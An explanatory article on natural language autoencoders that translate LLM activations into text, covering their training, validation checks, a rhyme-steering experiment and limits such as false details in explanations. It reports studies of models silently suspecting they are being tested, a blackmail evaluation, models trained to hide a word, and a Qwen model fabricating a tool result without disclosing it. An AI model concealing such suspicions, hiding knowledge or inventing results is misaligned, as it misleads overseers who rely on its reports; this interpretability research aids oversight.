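During testing, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Few people would have thought to train a probe for "the user is secretly a Russian speaker". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic found the cause with a tool that doesn't require researchers to guess it first.

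A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the target. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation in place of a token and writes a short explanation. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the explanation and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the pair for making

‖original activation − reconstructed activation‖²

small. Before this, both models practise on summaries of ordinary text, because otherwise the verbalizer writes nonsense. On the scale used earlier for sparse autoencoders, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction, the score is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after this practice, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

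In one of the Russian cases, the explanations mentioned Russian well before anything in the prompt hinted at it. This led the team to faulty training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose responses had not.

### How researchers checked the explanations

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an explanation is true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran several other checks.

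They first used five tests where they could predict what an activation should contain. Results on all five improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent.

The two models might also have developed a private code that only looks like English. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, reordered their points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor relies mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

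A third check tested cause and effect. Claude was writing a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it", and the explanation at the end of that line suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, along with related words, and reconstructed an activation from each version. They then added the difference to Claude's own activation:

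new activation = h + α ‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where h is Claude's activation, Δ the difference between the two reconstructions, and α the strength of the change. With a strong enough change, Claude stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

The most important use is detecting when Claude suspects a test but doesn't say so. This is also the hardest use to check, because nobody can observe what Claude really believes. The researchers instead changed things that should affect the suspicion. The explanations mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in real use, and more often when the researchers pushed the activations towards the idea of being tested. They generally mentioned it less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the explanations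 showed suspicion of testing in more than 5 per cent of transcripts. In seven of those 10, Claude never voiced the suspicion, so embeddings of what it wrote could hardly have revealed it.

The measure also missed some cases. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, references to being tested appeared less often in the explanations than in what Claude wrote, apparently because the researchers read only 50 tokens from each long response.

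### False explanations that still work

Explanations often contain false details. For example, one wrongly described a text on Korean historical records as mentioning a particular source. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more reliable.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that training can reward such mistakes, because an explanation succeeds if it helps the reconstructor pick out the right activation, and a false statement can do that. For example, naming the wrong Korean source still points towards Korean history. Dingeto similarly argues for judging each claim separately, because an explanation that produces a good reconstruction can include false claims. Anthropic's own results support the objection.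 Removing a false but related claim hurt reconstruction more than removing an unrelated one, although removing true claims hurt it most.

More training may not reduce false claims. Their rate stayed about the same during training in Anthropic's models, but *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that it rose in open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Apertus families. The paper's alternative training method, which rewards an explanation for describing the whole range of activations that fit it, slowed the increase.

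Results on hidden knowledge are promising but uneven. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied the method to activation differences between models trained to hide a word and the original models, and recovered the word for most of the trained models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave a Qwen model clerical tasks with a broken tool, kept the cases where it made up a result without disclosing it, and checked whether explanations showed that the model represented the result as fake. Scores varied so much with the random seed that the researchers didn't use this test to compare versions of the method.

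The explanations are therefore best for suggesting ideas that a researcher then tests with another method, such as a probe, an intervention or a search of the training data. Producing them also takes a lot of compute. Training on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics cards, and explaining each activation takes about 500 tokens.

A natural language autoencoder also describes only one activation at a time, so it can't replace distances between activations as a measure of how a model arranges texts.
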